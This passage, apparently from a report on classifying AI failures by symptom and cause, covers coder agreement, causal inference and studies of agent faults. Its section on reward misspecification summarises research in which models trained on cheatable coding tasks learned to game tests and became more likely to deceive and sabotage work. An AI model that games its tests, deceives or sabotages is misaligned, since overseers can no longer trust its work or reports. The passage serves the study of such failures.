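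These objections matter less to someone building a classification, who only has to choose among conditions already known to be causes. But the classification does depend on who "somebody" is. If a retailer rents its model and its staff record only the causes they can remove themselves, they will record a factual error in the model's weights as a missing workaround, and the supplier may never hear of it. Hospital investigators who leave out causes beyond their own authority make the same mistake.

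A reasonable rule is to stop tracing at a condition that someone could change to prevent both this failure and others, and to name the person or organisation that could change it. For the lamp, that probably means stopping at the job's handling of file names, with the missing alarm as a second cause. The staffing decision would be worth adding if other checks had lapsed after similar moves. Whatever the rule, it has to be the same for every case. If half the records stop at "old page in the input" and the other half at "nobody owned the index", the difference between the two totals reflects where the investigators chose to stop.

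### Where one category ends

Category boundaries are most useful where the required fix changes. A rebuild job that skips a file and one that crashes halfway through can share a category, because the same team would fix both in much the same way. A serving bug that drops a customer's message needs a separate category. *Evaluation Blindness* follows this principle by matching its classes to layers of the system, so that each failure goes to the team that owns the layer. It puts outdated regulations from a stale index in one class and a shift in a model's answers after an unannounced supplier update in another, although an operator could describe both as "the model gave a wrong answer".

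In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tagged 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 with the element or cause behind each failure, and grouped the tags into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. Systems that claim to detect criminality from a face belong to the first group. Better engineering can't fix them because a face doesn't carry that information, so the remedy is to withdraw the product. The researchers decided in advance to examine how the technology itself was connected to each failure and to set aside problems in the surrounding infrastructure. Their cases came from a database that journalists had helped to compile, so the tags are interpretations of published accounts, and an engineer would need to check a tag before acting on it.

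Fixes are difficult to use as boundaries because a fault can have several. The retailer could stop the fourth version of the lamp answer by rewriting the prompt or by deleting the archived page. Orthogonal Defect Classification, which Chillarege and colleagues at IBM published in 1992, avoids this problem by coding the correction that a programmer actually made. Its original eight defect types were function, interface, checking, assignment, timing, build, documentation and algorithm. The programmer also records whether the code was missing or incorrect. An "assignment" defect might be a variable with the wrong starting value, which takes a line or two to correct, while a "function" defect requires a change to the design. Programmers only have to report what they changed, which they know, and don't have to judge what went wrong in the development process.

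A second field records the trigger, the condition that exposed the defect, such as heavy load, recovery from an error or an unusual configuration. For the bug in the rebuild job, the trigger was the space in the file name. The defect type helps managers judge where in development the defect arose. A large share of function defects late in testing, for example, suggests that the design was not ready. The trigger helps testers see which conditions they failed to try.

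The scheme works less well for AI models. Nobody can assign a defect type until a fault has been corrected, and some AI faults never are. If the retailer deals with a false belief in the weights by adding a line to the prompt, it will record a prompt defect. A supplier that fixes many different faults with one round of further training would record them all as "retraining", and readers would learn very little about any of them from that label. The trigger is easier to apply to AI models, because an observer can often establish which inputs expose a failure before anyone knows how to correct it.

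### Several causes, and the evidence for each

Mackie's analysis doesn't guarantee that a result has a single cause, and a classification shouldn't require one. In the fourth lamp case, a record that allowed only one cause would omit either the instruction or the archived page.

His analysis also suggests what an investigator must establish. Saying that the stale index caused the answer usually implies four things: a stale index can produce such an answer under certain other conditions, the index was stale that day, those other conditions held, and nothing else present would have produced the answer anyway. A log can confirm the second and perhaps the third. The fourth is easy to forget, but an investigator could check it by giving the model the September page and asking the same question.

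Correlation is weak support for a causal label. A barometer falls before a storm because air pressure affects both, and pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. Wrong answers might likewise become more common when the servers are busy only because a sale brings both extra customers and a batch of new policy pages. Adding artificial load on a quiet day would help show whether load itself causes the errors. A test must also affect the errors only through the suspected cause. If an engineer rebuilds the index and restarts the servers in the same minute, and the wrong answers stop, the restart may have fixed a different fault.

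A failed repair can also mislead. Suppose the index is stale, but the model's weights also encode the sixty-day rule so strongly that the model would give it whatever was on the page. The engineer rebuilds the index, sees the same answer, and concludes the index was fine. Mackie discusses a man whose heart is pierced by two bullets at the same moment. Neither bullet was necessary for his death, and Mackie thinks our ordinary idea of a cause doesn't clearly settle such cases, which leaves us free to adopt a rule. For a list of failures, the sensible rule is to record both causes, since the wrong answers will continue until someone fixes both.

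Anyone who assigns a causal label should therefore note whether it rests on a guess from the symptom, a trace that shows the suspected steps, or an experiment that changed only the suspected cause.

### Unsafe actions first, causes second

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, separates the description of what goes wrong from the explanation. Leveson argued that many accidents happen without any component breaking. The legs and software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander each worked as designed, but the craft was probably lost in 1999 because the software registered a signal from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

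Analysts using STPA first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. They then go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe, using four standard possibilities. If we treat "tell the customer her return deadline" as the action, the list might look like this:

| Way in which the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody provides it when needed | The assistant gives no deadline to a customer who has two days left |
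| Someone provides it when it does harm | The assistant states sixty days for a purchase with a thirty-day limit |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant gives the deadline only after the customer has posted the lamp |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The answer breaks off before the sentence that limits the sixty-day rule to older purchases |

The analysts write causal scenarios for each entry only after this step. Following standard prompts, they consider the controller's rules for choosing an action, its picture of the situation, the information it receives, and the path by which the action takes effect. For the second row, the pushy system prompt is a fault in the rules, the stale index and the false belief in the weights give a wrong picture of the policy, and the dropped message is missing information. The fourth prompt suggests a cause we haven't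 considered, in which the assistant writes the right answer but the website displays an old one from its cache.

The analysis lists unsafe actions and causal scenarios separately, so nobody has to choose between the two groupings. But the scenarios are hypotheses that analysts usually write before anything has failed, and they don't show how often each cause occurs. They also depend on the diagram. If it leaves out the clerk who saves the policy files, the analysts are unlikely to consider her file names as a cause.

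### Research Domain Criteria

Psychiatry has tried to build a classification from underlying mechanisms. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) began its Research Domain Criteria project around 2009, largely because it was dissatisfied with the symptom-based categories of the DSM. The framework is organised by broad domains of functioning, such as responses to threat, responses to reward, and cognition, rather than by disorder. Researchers study each domain at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and self-report. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then the director of NIMH, announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories.

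Some results in psychiatry support grouping by underlying cause. In 2016, Clementz and colleagues used cognitive tests, eye movements and brain recordings to sort people with psychosis into three "biotypes". These groups cut across the diagnoses of schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder, and matched differences in brain structure better than the diagnoses did.

Other groups based on mechanism have been hard to reproduce. In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues reported that they had used brain scans to divide depression into four subtypes. Two years later, Dinga and colleagues applied the same procedure to another sample and found no good statistical evidence that the subtypes existed. Even a correct mechanism may not lead to a treatment. In an NIMH-supported trial, Krystal and colleagues (2020) gave the drug aticaprant to patients who had lost the ability to feel pleasure.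 As predicted, it increased activity in a reward region of the brain, and it also modestly improved the symptom. Johnson & Johnson ended its late-stage trials of the drug for depression in 2025 because it did not work well enough.

In more than fifteen years, the framework has shaped much research, but clinicians don't diagnose with it, and its designers never meant it, in its current form, to replace the DSM. Insel said in 2017 that his years of promoting neuroscience and genetics at NIMH had produced excellent papers without reducing suicide or hospital admissions. This is a discouraging precedent for classifying AI failures purely by mechanism, though AI researchers have the large advantage of being able to train the same system twice with one condition changed and compare the results.

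### Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation

Researchers made that sort of comparison in work on AI agents that competently do the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Reward misspecification occurs when the designers set a reward that encourages behavior they did not want. In a well-known 2016 example from OpenAI, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire as it went, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

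An agent can also fail when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best known uses a simple video game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts on the left of each level and has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

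The boat and the CoinRun agent share the symptom of skilfully pursuing something their designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues point out that you can tell the causes apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. The boat's circling in the lagoon scores very well, so the reward is at fault. The CoinRun agent scores badly when it runs past the coin, which means the reward was fine and the agent learned something else from it.

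The two causes need different fixes. In CoinRun, no improvement to the reward would have helped, but placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

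Which condition people call "the cause" of a failure is partly a choice. When an agent is trained on levels where the coin never moves, "move right" and "get the coin" fit the training levels equally well. The agent learned the wrong rule, "move right", both because the coin's position was fixed and because direction was apparently easier for its learning algorithm to learn than coins. Each is an inus condition, which means it was insufficient alone but a necessary part of a combination that was sufficient, though not the only one that could produce the failure. People name the coin's position as the cause because it is easier to change.

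The label also covers more than one mechanism. To find out whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent also had a second component, the critic, which estimates how promising a situation is and guides the learning. The critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value being near the wall.

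Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation relies on behaviour more than the name suggests. A policy meets the definition if it earns little reward in the new setting and its path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following a fixed, unoptimised routine. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably went to the wrong square was given a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved was given 0.07. The test distinguishes a wrong goal from a loss of skill, but it doesn't show why the agent has that goal. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

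Later work has widened the category and made its boundary harder to draw. The 2022 paper added an example of a language model that had seen sums where it needed to ask for the values of unknown letters. When given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?" *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that correctly went for the coin without any reward information from the new levels. But that agent kept learning in those levels, while the original agents encountered them only after training, so the two results are not directly comparable.

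In current language models, one failure can have both causes. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on programming tasks where cheating could pass the tests. The models learned to cheat, which is reward misspecification, but they also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated settings, though nobody had rewarded this. When the researchers used a training prompt to tell the models that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, the models still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Better tests would remove the cheating itself.

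Flattery is harder to assign to a cause. If human raters preferred flattering answers, the reward was wrong. If they preferred correct answers, but the correct answers in training were usually also agreeable, the model may have generalised badly. Scoring a flattering answer with the original reward would help distinguish these causes, if the developer kept it and it gives sensible scores on new kinds of conversation. Outsiders usually can't run this test.

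### M-CARE

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a single-author preprint, is the most explicit attempt to classify AI behaviour by mechanism. It gives a 13-part format for case reports, modelled on medical ones, and sorts 20 cases into five categories by where the main cause lies. It is part of a larger programme set out in *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), which divides a system into a Core (the trained weights) and Shells (its instructions and surroundings). Jeong reasons that the categories should lead to treatments, because a fault in the instructions calls for new instructions and a fault in the weights calls for new training. He describes this treatment framework as still entirely theoretical.

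Several of its design choices are good. A case can belong to more than one category. Each report has a place for alternative explanations, and another for how the observer obtained the data. Jeong also grades the evidence for each case:

| Level | Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-report or anecdote | 8 |
| 2 | Structured observation with partial controls | 11 |
| 3 | Controlled experiment | 1 |
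| 4 | Controlled experiment that another group has replicated | 0 |

By this grading, 19 of the 20 cases fall in the two lowest levels. All eight Level 1 cases come from one AI agent, Hazel_OC, which posted reports on a social platform about its own behaviour. Jeong acknowledges that the accuracy of these reports is uncertain and that several of the "conditions" may be aspects of one agent's behaviour.

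The largest category contains seven cases that Jeong attributes to training on human ratings, which he argues rewards a model for seeming competent and agreeable. In one of them, the agent Hazel_OC reported that it had received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days, had asked no clarifying questions, and had interpreted 54% of them correctly. If the report is accurate, the symptom is clear enough, but the causal label is based largely on the agent's own explanation that such training penalises showing uncertainty. Supporting the label would require comparing a model before and after that training with everything else unchanged, and none of the seven cases includes such a comparison.

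The treatment doesn't fit the label very well either. After someone added a rule to the agent's instructions about asking for clarification, the agent reported no rework for ten days. Jeong concludes that instructions readily treat the condition, although he also writes that instructions alone can at best relieve a fault in the weights. Perhaps the missing rule was also a cause, in which case the record should list both. Jeong also cites this case and one in which the agent followed instructions too rigidly as similar behaviours that his system separates by mechanism. But both are in the same category, and only the second is also in another.

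The single Level 3 case is stronger. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played repeated rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Without special instructions, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds. When Jeong told one to be aggressive and the other never to lose, cooperation fell to about 20%. Each condition had ten matches and only the instructions differed, so this is reasonable evidence that the instructions caused the drop in that game.

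Jeong's extension to other games is less convincing. He rates the influence of instructions at 0.58 in Avalon, 0.35 in Codenames and 0.10 in chess, but the measured changes before rescaling were 0.22, 0.22 and 0.24. He cautions that the ratings are meant only to rank the games and calls the ranking robust, but the order of these three depends on the rescaling. Even a solid result about instructions wouldn't support the category about training on human ratings. He plans to compare models before and after that kind of training to see where their cooperative habits come from. Applying the same comparison to the failure to ask questions would be the first direct test of his largest category.

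## Measuring whether the categories work

To test a list of failure categories, researchers can measure whether different coders put the same case in the same category and how far a failure's symptom narrows down its cause. A list can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so it needs both.

### Agreement between coders

Suppose two of the retailer's staff read the same 100 complaints and decide separately whether each one belongs in "outdated policy given as current". They give the same answer on 80. Some of those matches would occur even if both were guessing. If each says yes to a random half of the complaints, they will both say yes to about 25 and both say no to about 25, which makes 50 matches by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

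kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the two coders, this gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, so their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to full agreement.

The expected agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label, so kappa can be low despite high agreement when a category is very common or very rare. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners made a yes-or-no judgement about 60 eyes and agreed on 53 (88%). Of those matches, 52 were "yes" and one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. If 27 had been "yes" and 26 "no", kappa would have been 0.77.

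Serious AI failures are often rare, so a single complaint can decide whether their category looks excellent or mediocre. Suppose each coder marks two of the 100 complaints as leaks of another customer's data. If they mark the same two, kappa is 1. If they share only one, they still agree on 98 complaints, but kappa drops to 0.49. If they share none, kappa falls slightly below zero. Publishing the raw counts beside kappa helps, as does adding extra suspected cases of rare failures to the test sample.

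An overall kappa can also hide weak categories, so *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises calculating kappa for each category separately. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents doing research tasks, found that agreement varied across its categories. Coders could more easily judge failures that left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicted the agent's report. They had more difficulty judging failures in how the agent assessed its own work, and the paper treats its findings on those as less certain.

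### The DSM-5 field trials

Psychiatrists have tested agreement on their categories under harder conditions than most AI researchers have. For *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians at one of eleven academic centres interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. Neither knew the patient's earlier diagnoses or followed a research script. The sample was large enough for a reasonably precise kappa on 23 diagnoses, including these:

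| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia | 0.78 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder, adults | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, adults | −0.004 |

The researchers rated five of the 23 diagnoses "very good", nine "good", six "questionable" and three "unacceptable". *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the same journal issue, called the results mixed. On the researchers' scale "good" starts at 0.40, which seems generous. Other fields use different words for the same values, so a reader should look at the number rather than the label.

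The kappa of 0.56 for bipolar I disorder combines very different results from two sites, 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio. A company that tests its failure categories on one experienced team should likewise expect different results when the night shift uses them.

The low figure for depression is more surprising, because the criteria hadn't changed since the previous edition. The researchers point to patients with several disorders at once as a possible explanation. One clinician might diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder in a patient, while another decides that post-traumatic stress disorder explains all the symptoms. They would agree on the last diagnosis and disagree on the other three. Coders of AI failures face the same choice when an agent misreads an instruction, repeats a step and then stops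 too early. If the rules don't state whether to label all three or only the earliest, two coders who see the same events can produce different records.

The design of the DSM-5 trials also lowered the figures. In many reliability tests for DSM-IV, two clinicians watched the same videotaped interview, so both had the same evidence. In the DSM-5 trials, each clinician asked different questions, and the patient may have given different answers. Studies of AI failures usually resemble the videotape design, with every coder reading the same transcript or bug report. Their kappas don't include the disagreement that arises when two engineers receive the same complaint and each decides which logs to pull. A company could measure this disagreement by giving both engineers only the complaint and the usual access to its systems.

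### Agreement after discussion

Coders who disagree normally discuss their differences, which often improves the final labels but makes the agreement figure harder to interpret. If two coders match on 60 of 100 cases, with 50 matches expected by chance, kappa is 0.2. If they then discuss the 40 cases on which they differ and settle 30 of them, they match on 90 and kappa rises to 0.8. But one coder may have given way because the other was senior, or because they wanted to finish. The definitions may be as vague as before, and a new coder who has only the written definitions may still do little better than chance.

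The agreement figure for Paul and Nandy's 150 incidents is hard to interpret. Two researchers coded each incident separately, and the codes were then merged into 23 failure modes. Paul and Nandy report a kappa of 0.84 "after two reconciliation rounds" but give no figure from before reconciliation. If the coders rewrote the definitions and then coded fresh incidents, 0.84 is good evidence that others could use the categories. If they discussed the same incidents until they mostly agreed, it is evidence of little more than that they resolved their disagreements. The paper's wording fits either procedure. MAST's 0.88, which followed repeated rounds of refinement, calls for similar caution.

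*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) handles this better by reporting agreement both before and after discussion. Two annotators classified explanations of language-model failures, and on one dataset they agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases before any discussion. After a calibration discussion, agreement on that classification was 88.2% overall. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, and with only 21 cases the first has a 95% interval of 50% to 86%. Still, reporting both lets readers see that the discussion accounted for some of the agreement.

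Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, studied failures in systems where language models plan, use tools and act over many steps. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because coders interpreted borderline cases differently. The team rewrote the rules and froze them. A second person practised on separate cases and then coded 150 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa for the type of failure was 0.65 on these cases and 0.72 on 80 failures from research papers. These figures are lower than 0.84 but more useful, because they estimate the agreement a trained newcomer would achieve.

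Li and colleagues also compared a human coder with a language model. Agreement on GitHub failure types was 0.81, higher than between the two human coders. Li and colleagues report this only as supporting evidence, which seems right because their process used language-model suggestions to propose candidate labels, so the human and the model may not have been fully independent.

Annotators can reach high agreement without discussion when the labels are simple enough. In *Sentry* (2026), two annotators gave yes-or-no labels to agent failures and reached kappas between 0.82 and 0.89 before discussing any disagreements.

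### When agreement tells an engineer nothing

Coders can agree perfectly on categories that don't help engineers find the cause of a failure. Suppose the retailer has 100 wrong answers, 40 of them caused by the stale index, and half of the 100 end with an offer of further help. Two coders sort the answers by whether they end with an offer and never disagree, so kappa is 1. The engineers then find that the stale index caused 20 of the 50 answers with an offer and 20 of the 50 without. The rate is 40% in both groups, so knowing an answer's category doesn't help the engineers predict whether the stale index caused it.

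Agreement between coders still matters. The report on the DSM-5 trials notes that a diagnosis can't be valid if clinicians can't agree on who has it. When coders disagree about how to classify AI failures, cases that belong in one category end up in another, which usually blurs the link between symptom and cause. A weak link may therefore come from bad definitions or from a symptom that has many causes.

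Three quantities describe the link. The simplest is the probability of a cause given a symptom:

P(cause | symptom) = cases with both the symptom and the cause / cases with the symptom

For the offer of further help and the stale index, this is 20/50, or 0.4. To see whether 0.4 is informative, we have to compare it with how common the cause is overall. The ratio is called lift:

lift = P(cause | symptom) / P(cause)

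The stale index caused 40 of all 100 wrong answers, so lift is 0.4/0.4 = 1, which means that seeing the symptom doesn't make the stale index any more or less likely to be the cause. A lift of 3 would mean the cause is three times as common among cases with the symptom as among all cases.

Both quantities concern one symptom and one cause. Entropy covers a whole list of causes. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss:

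H(cause) = −Σ P(cause) × log₂ P(cause)

The entropy H(cause), a sum over all the causes, measures how uncertain the cause of a failure is before anyone knows the symptom. The conditional entropy H(cause | symptom) measures the uncertainty that remains once the symptom is known. It is the average of the entropy of the causes within each symptom group, weighted by group size. It is zero if every symptom has exactly one cause. If it equals H(cause), knowing the symptom doesn't help engineers find the cause.

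### Faults in forty agent code bases

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) has the best published data for trying these measures on AI agents. The team collected 13,602 bug-related reports and code changes from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents, and drew a sample of 385. Two of the researchers read each one and assigned it a fault type, a symptom and a root cause. The team then used a standard algorithm to find labels that tended to occur together.

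These are their five strongest links from symptom to cause. The last two columns are calculated from their published counts:

| Symptom | Cause | Cases with this cause | P(cause given symptom) | P(cause) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency installation errors | Dependency drift | 26 of 28 | 93% | 22% | 4.2 |
| Build errors | Dependency drift | 18 of 32 | 56% | 22% | 2.6 |
| Agent behaviour anomalies | State-management complexity | 12 of 24 | 50% | 14% | 3.5 |
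| Errors in calls to the language model | Unstable model interface | 10 of 22 | 45% | 12% | 3.9 |
| Unhandled exceptions | Failures to pass errors on properly | 19 of 45 | 42% | 8% | 5.3 |

Dependency drift means that outside software the project relies on has changed and no longer works with it. It causes nearly all installation failures, so engineers can reasonably check for it first. Half of the agent behaviour anomalies, which include repeated steps, lost context and agents abandoning their assigned roles, came from problems in how the system tracked its state. State tracking is therefore a good place to start looking, but an engineer who always assumed it was the cause would be wrong half the time.

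The last row has the lowest probability and the highest lift. Unhandled exceptions, errors that crash the program because no code deals with them, make one fairly rare cause more than five times as likely, but most of them have some other cause. Lift measures how much a symptom should change an engineer's estimate of a cause's probability, while P(cause | symptom) is how often an engineer who assumes that cause will be right.

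The two largest symptom groups, data and validation errors (80 cases) and runtime errors (68), are missing from the table because neither has a link among the top five. Presumably, then, no single cause explains more than about 42% of either. Shah and colleagues suggest that faults from many components surface as runtime errors only after several steps. The symptoms engineers see most often therefore seem to be among the least informative about the cause.

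Across all twelve causes in the study, entropy is about 2.9 bits. Within the 28 installation errors, it falls to roughly 0.4 bits. Within the 24 behaviour anomalies, it is between 1 and 2.7 bits, depending on how the twelve cases without state problems divide among the other causes. Calculating the full conditional entropy would require the complete table of symptoms against causes, which someone could build from the data Shah and colleagues have released.

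The published tables also allow a narrower calculation, on the single question of whether dependency drift caused the fault. Before anyone looks at symptoms, the uncertainty is 0.76 bits. Knowing only whether the case is an installation error reduces it to 0.61 bits, a drop of about a fifth. The drop is no larger, even though an installation error correctly indicates dependency drift 93% of the time, because installation errors make up only a small share of cases and we learn little from the symptom's absence in the rest.

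The reverse calculation shows why. Of the 79 cases of dependency drift, only 26 (33%) appeared as installation errors. Another 18 appeared as build errors, and 35 appeared in other ways. A team that watched only for failed installations would miss two-thirds of its drift cases. Lift doesn't show this difference because it has the same value in both directions.

It is easy to confuse how often a cause produces a symptom with how often that symptom comes from that cause. Shah and colleagues found that 67% of faults in exception handling appeared as unhandled exceptions. The counts imply that 18 of 45 unhandled exceptions, or 40%, came from such faults.

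P(cause | symptom) also depends on how common each cause is, so a figure from one collection may be wrong in another. Suppose a company controls its software versions tightly, and drift causes only 2% of its failures instead of 22%. If each cause still leads to installation errors at the same rate as in the study, only about half of that company's installation errors will come from drift, down from 93%. Real collections differ this much. Li and colleagues attributed 26.3% of their GitHub failures to external tools or interfaces, but only 2.8% of those from research papers. They warn that the gap may reflect what each source tends to report.

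### Limits of the study

Shah and colleagues drew their sample from closed issues and merged fixes in Python projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. This gave them good evidence about causes, since a merged fix usually shows what was wrong. But the sample leaves out failures that nobody reported or fixed, which probably differ from the rest. The team also removed reports that developers couldn't reproduce. This is sensible for ordinary bugs, but language models can give different answers to the same question, so it may have excluded some real failures. The strongest link between a symptom and a cause concerns software installation, an old problem that customers won't see.

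The totals don't match either. The symptom table adds up to 352 cases and the cause table to 361, although Shah and colleagues describe all 385 faults as having both labels. The four groups of fault types add up to only 370. They don't explain the differences. The lift for installation errors is fairly robust to these gaps. It would be 4.5 if none of the 24 cases missing from the cause table involved dependency drift, and 3.5 if all of them did.

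The study's kappas measure agreement on selecting and sorting repositories, not on the fault categories. Two annotators reached 0.32 when choosing which repositories to include, then 0.83 after reconciling their differences and refining the criteria. The kappa for sorting the repositories into frameworks, applications, libraries and tools was 0.86. The two researchers who coded the faults worked in batches of 25 and met after each batch to resolve disagreements. That may well have produced careful labels, but we can't tell whether two other people would assign the same symptoms and causes.

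The same coders assigned both the symptom and the cause of each fault while looking at the fix. A coder who has just written "dependency installation error" may choose "dependency drift" out of habit. Some of the labels also nearly imply each other. An unhandled exception is an error that the program failed to deal with, and the linked cause is a failure to deal with errors properly. To keep the first label from influencing the second, one person could code symptoms from the original report alone while another coded causes from the fix.

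The groups are also small. State problems caused 12 of 24 behaviour anomalies, which gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 69% for their share. For installation errors and drift, the interval is 77% to 98%. Twelve symptoms and twelve causes make 144 possible pairs, and the five strongest will usually look somewhat stronger than they are. Testing a new sample would show how many of these links recur. Shah and colleagues describe the links as patterns of co-occurrence, not proof of causation, and intend them as a guide to where to look.

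In their survey, 145 developers rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average, which suggests that practitioners recognise them. The ratings don't show whether practitioners can apply the types consistently or use them to find a cause.

### Recurrence and repair

Besides agreement between clinicians, psychiatrists have long used other tests of a diagnosis, such as whether patients who share it follow a similar course and respond to the same treatment. The equivalent tests for a category of AI failures are whether its cases recur in similar ways and whether the same fix works on them.

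To test recurrence, the retailer could count how many of the failures it closed in one quarter came back in the next, category by category. If every category has about the same rate, the categories don't help predict recurrence. The count needs a baseline, because some failures disappear without repair. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed tasks three times each, using teams of language-model agents. The original failure returned in all three runs for only 41% of the tasks, although nobody had fixed anything.

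Success after a repair can mislead in the same way. Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and more than half of the new attempts failed. In another case, a team of agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The web pages it opened didn't contain the data. On a rerun it answered 30%, said it was relying on general weather patterns, and was marked correct. That answer was a lucky guess, so it isn't evidence that rerunning fixes that category of failure.

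Luan and colleagues tested whether symptoms could guide repair, using four categories adapted from MAST: broken constraints, repetition without progress, unresolved errors, and mismatches between plan and action. When a program detected one of these symptoms, it replayed the recorded run up to that point and gave the agents an instruction suited to the symptom. A single intervention of this kind repaired 20.15% of the failures. Intervening at a random step without information about the symptom repaired 3.73%, and up to three complete reruns repaired 6.90%.

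This is good evidence that the symptoms carry useful information about repair, but weaker evidence for the four categories themselves, because the program used the symptom both to choose the step and to word the instruction. Most of the gain could have come from intervening at the right step. A more direct test would intervene at the same step with an instruction written for the wrong category. If that worked equally well, anyone using the scheme could merge the categories for repair.

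A simpler version of the test needs only an ordinary repair log. An evaluator can count how often each fix was tried and how often it worked in each category, then compare the results with the overall rates. In Luan and colleagues' data, complete reruns repaired between 4% and 10% of failures in each of the four categories. With so few successes, the differences between categories could easily be due to chance, so knowing the category gave little help in deciding whether to try a rerun. Whether to act on a probable cause or diagnose first also depends on the consequences of a wrong fix.

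### When to split, merge or add a category

The share of cases in "other" is worth tracking each month, but it often combines cases that fit none of the categories with cases that would probably fit one if the coder had more evidence. Li and colleagues use general labels for failures whose source is clear but whose details are not, and one of these labels covers 6.4% of their GitHub failures. If cases with too little evidence become more common, the company needs better logs, whereas a rise in well-documented cases that fit nowhere probably means it needs a new category.

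The word "other" in a published table can also refer to named categories. In Paul and Nandy's table, the rows for other failure modes add up to about 16% of incidents and cover the modes that didn't make the top three in their group. Eight modes share roughly 24 incidents, an average of about three each, which is too few for reliable conclusions about agreement or causes.

A fair test of coverage keeps the categories fixed while coding new cases. Li and colleagues fixed theirs before coding 69 failures from twelve later studies. They also checked 50 of their GitHub failures against MAST, which covers only teams of agents, and judged that 39 (78%) had no suitable category there and would have to be labeled "other".

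Li and colleagues put failures that look alike into separate categories if they differ in cause, diagnostic signs, or remedy. For example, a tool call may fail because the agent invented an argument or because an outside service was down. A symptom classification can separate such failures only by something a coder can observe.

Of the retailer's 100 weekly complaints, the stale index caused 60 and the pushy system prompt caused 40, so the cause is almost as uncertain as a coin toss, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Suppose the coders separate complaints about policies that changed in the past month from complaints about older ones. The index caused 50 of the 55 complaints in the recent group, and the prompt caused 35 of the 45 in the older group. Conditional entropy falls to 0.59 bits, and each group has an obvious cause to investigate first. The split is worth keeping if a coder who had no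 part in designing it can apply it and if it does as well on next month's complaints, since any split will appear to help a little on the cases that suggested it.

Two categories are candidates for a merger when coders often confuse them and the same fixes work on both. In the DSM-5 trials, clinicians could not reliably tell the proposed mixed anxiety-depressive disorder from depression or generalized anxiety, so its kappa was close to zero. Autism spectrum disorder, which merged several earlier diagnoses, had a kappa of 0.69. Merging tends to raise agreement because coders have fewer boundaries to disagree about. A single category called "wrong answer" would have excellent agreement but be useless to engineers. A merged category therefore has to pass the tests of cause and repair again.

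Each time the categories change, someone has to recode the old cases, as Li and colleagues did while building their taxonomy. If the retailer splits a category in November without recoding October's complaints, its chart will show one problem ending and two new ones beginning, even if the assistant is still making the same mistakes.

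## Finding the cause of an AI failure

A complaint labelled "outdated policy given as current" has at least five possible causes: the stale index, the dropped message, false information in the weights, the overly forceful system prompt, and a website that displays an old answer from its cache. The retailer's engineer can identify the cause in five steps if she has the right access.

### Five steps, and the access they need

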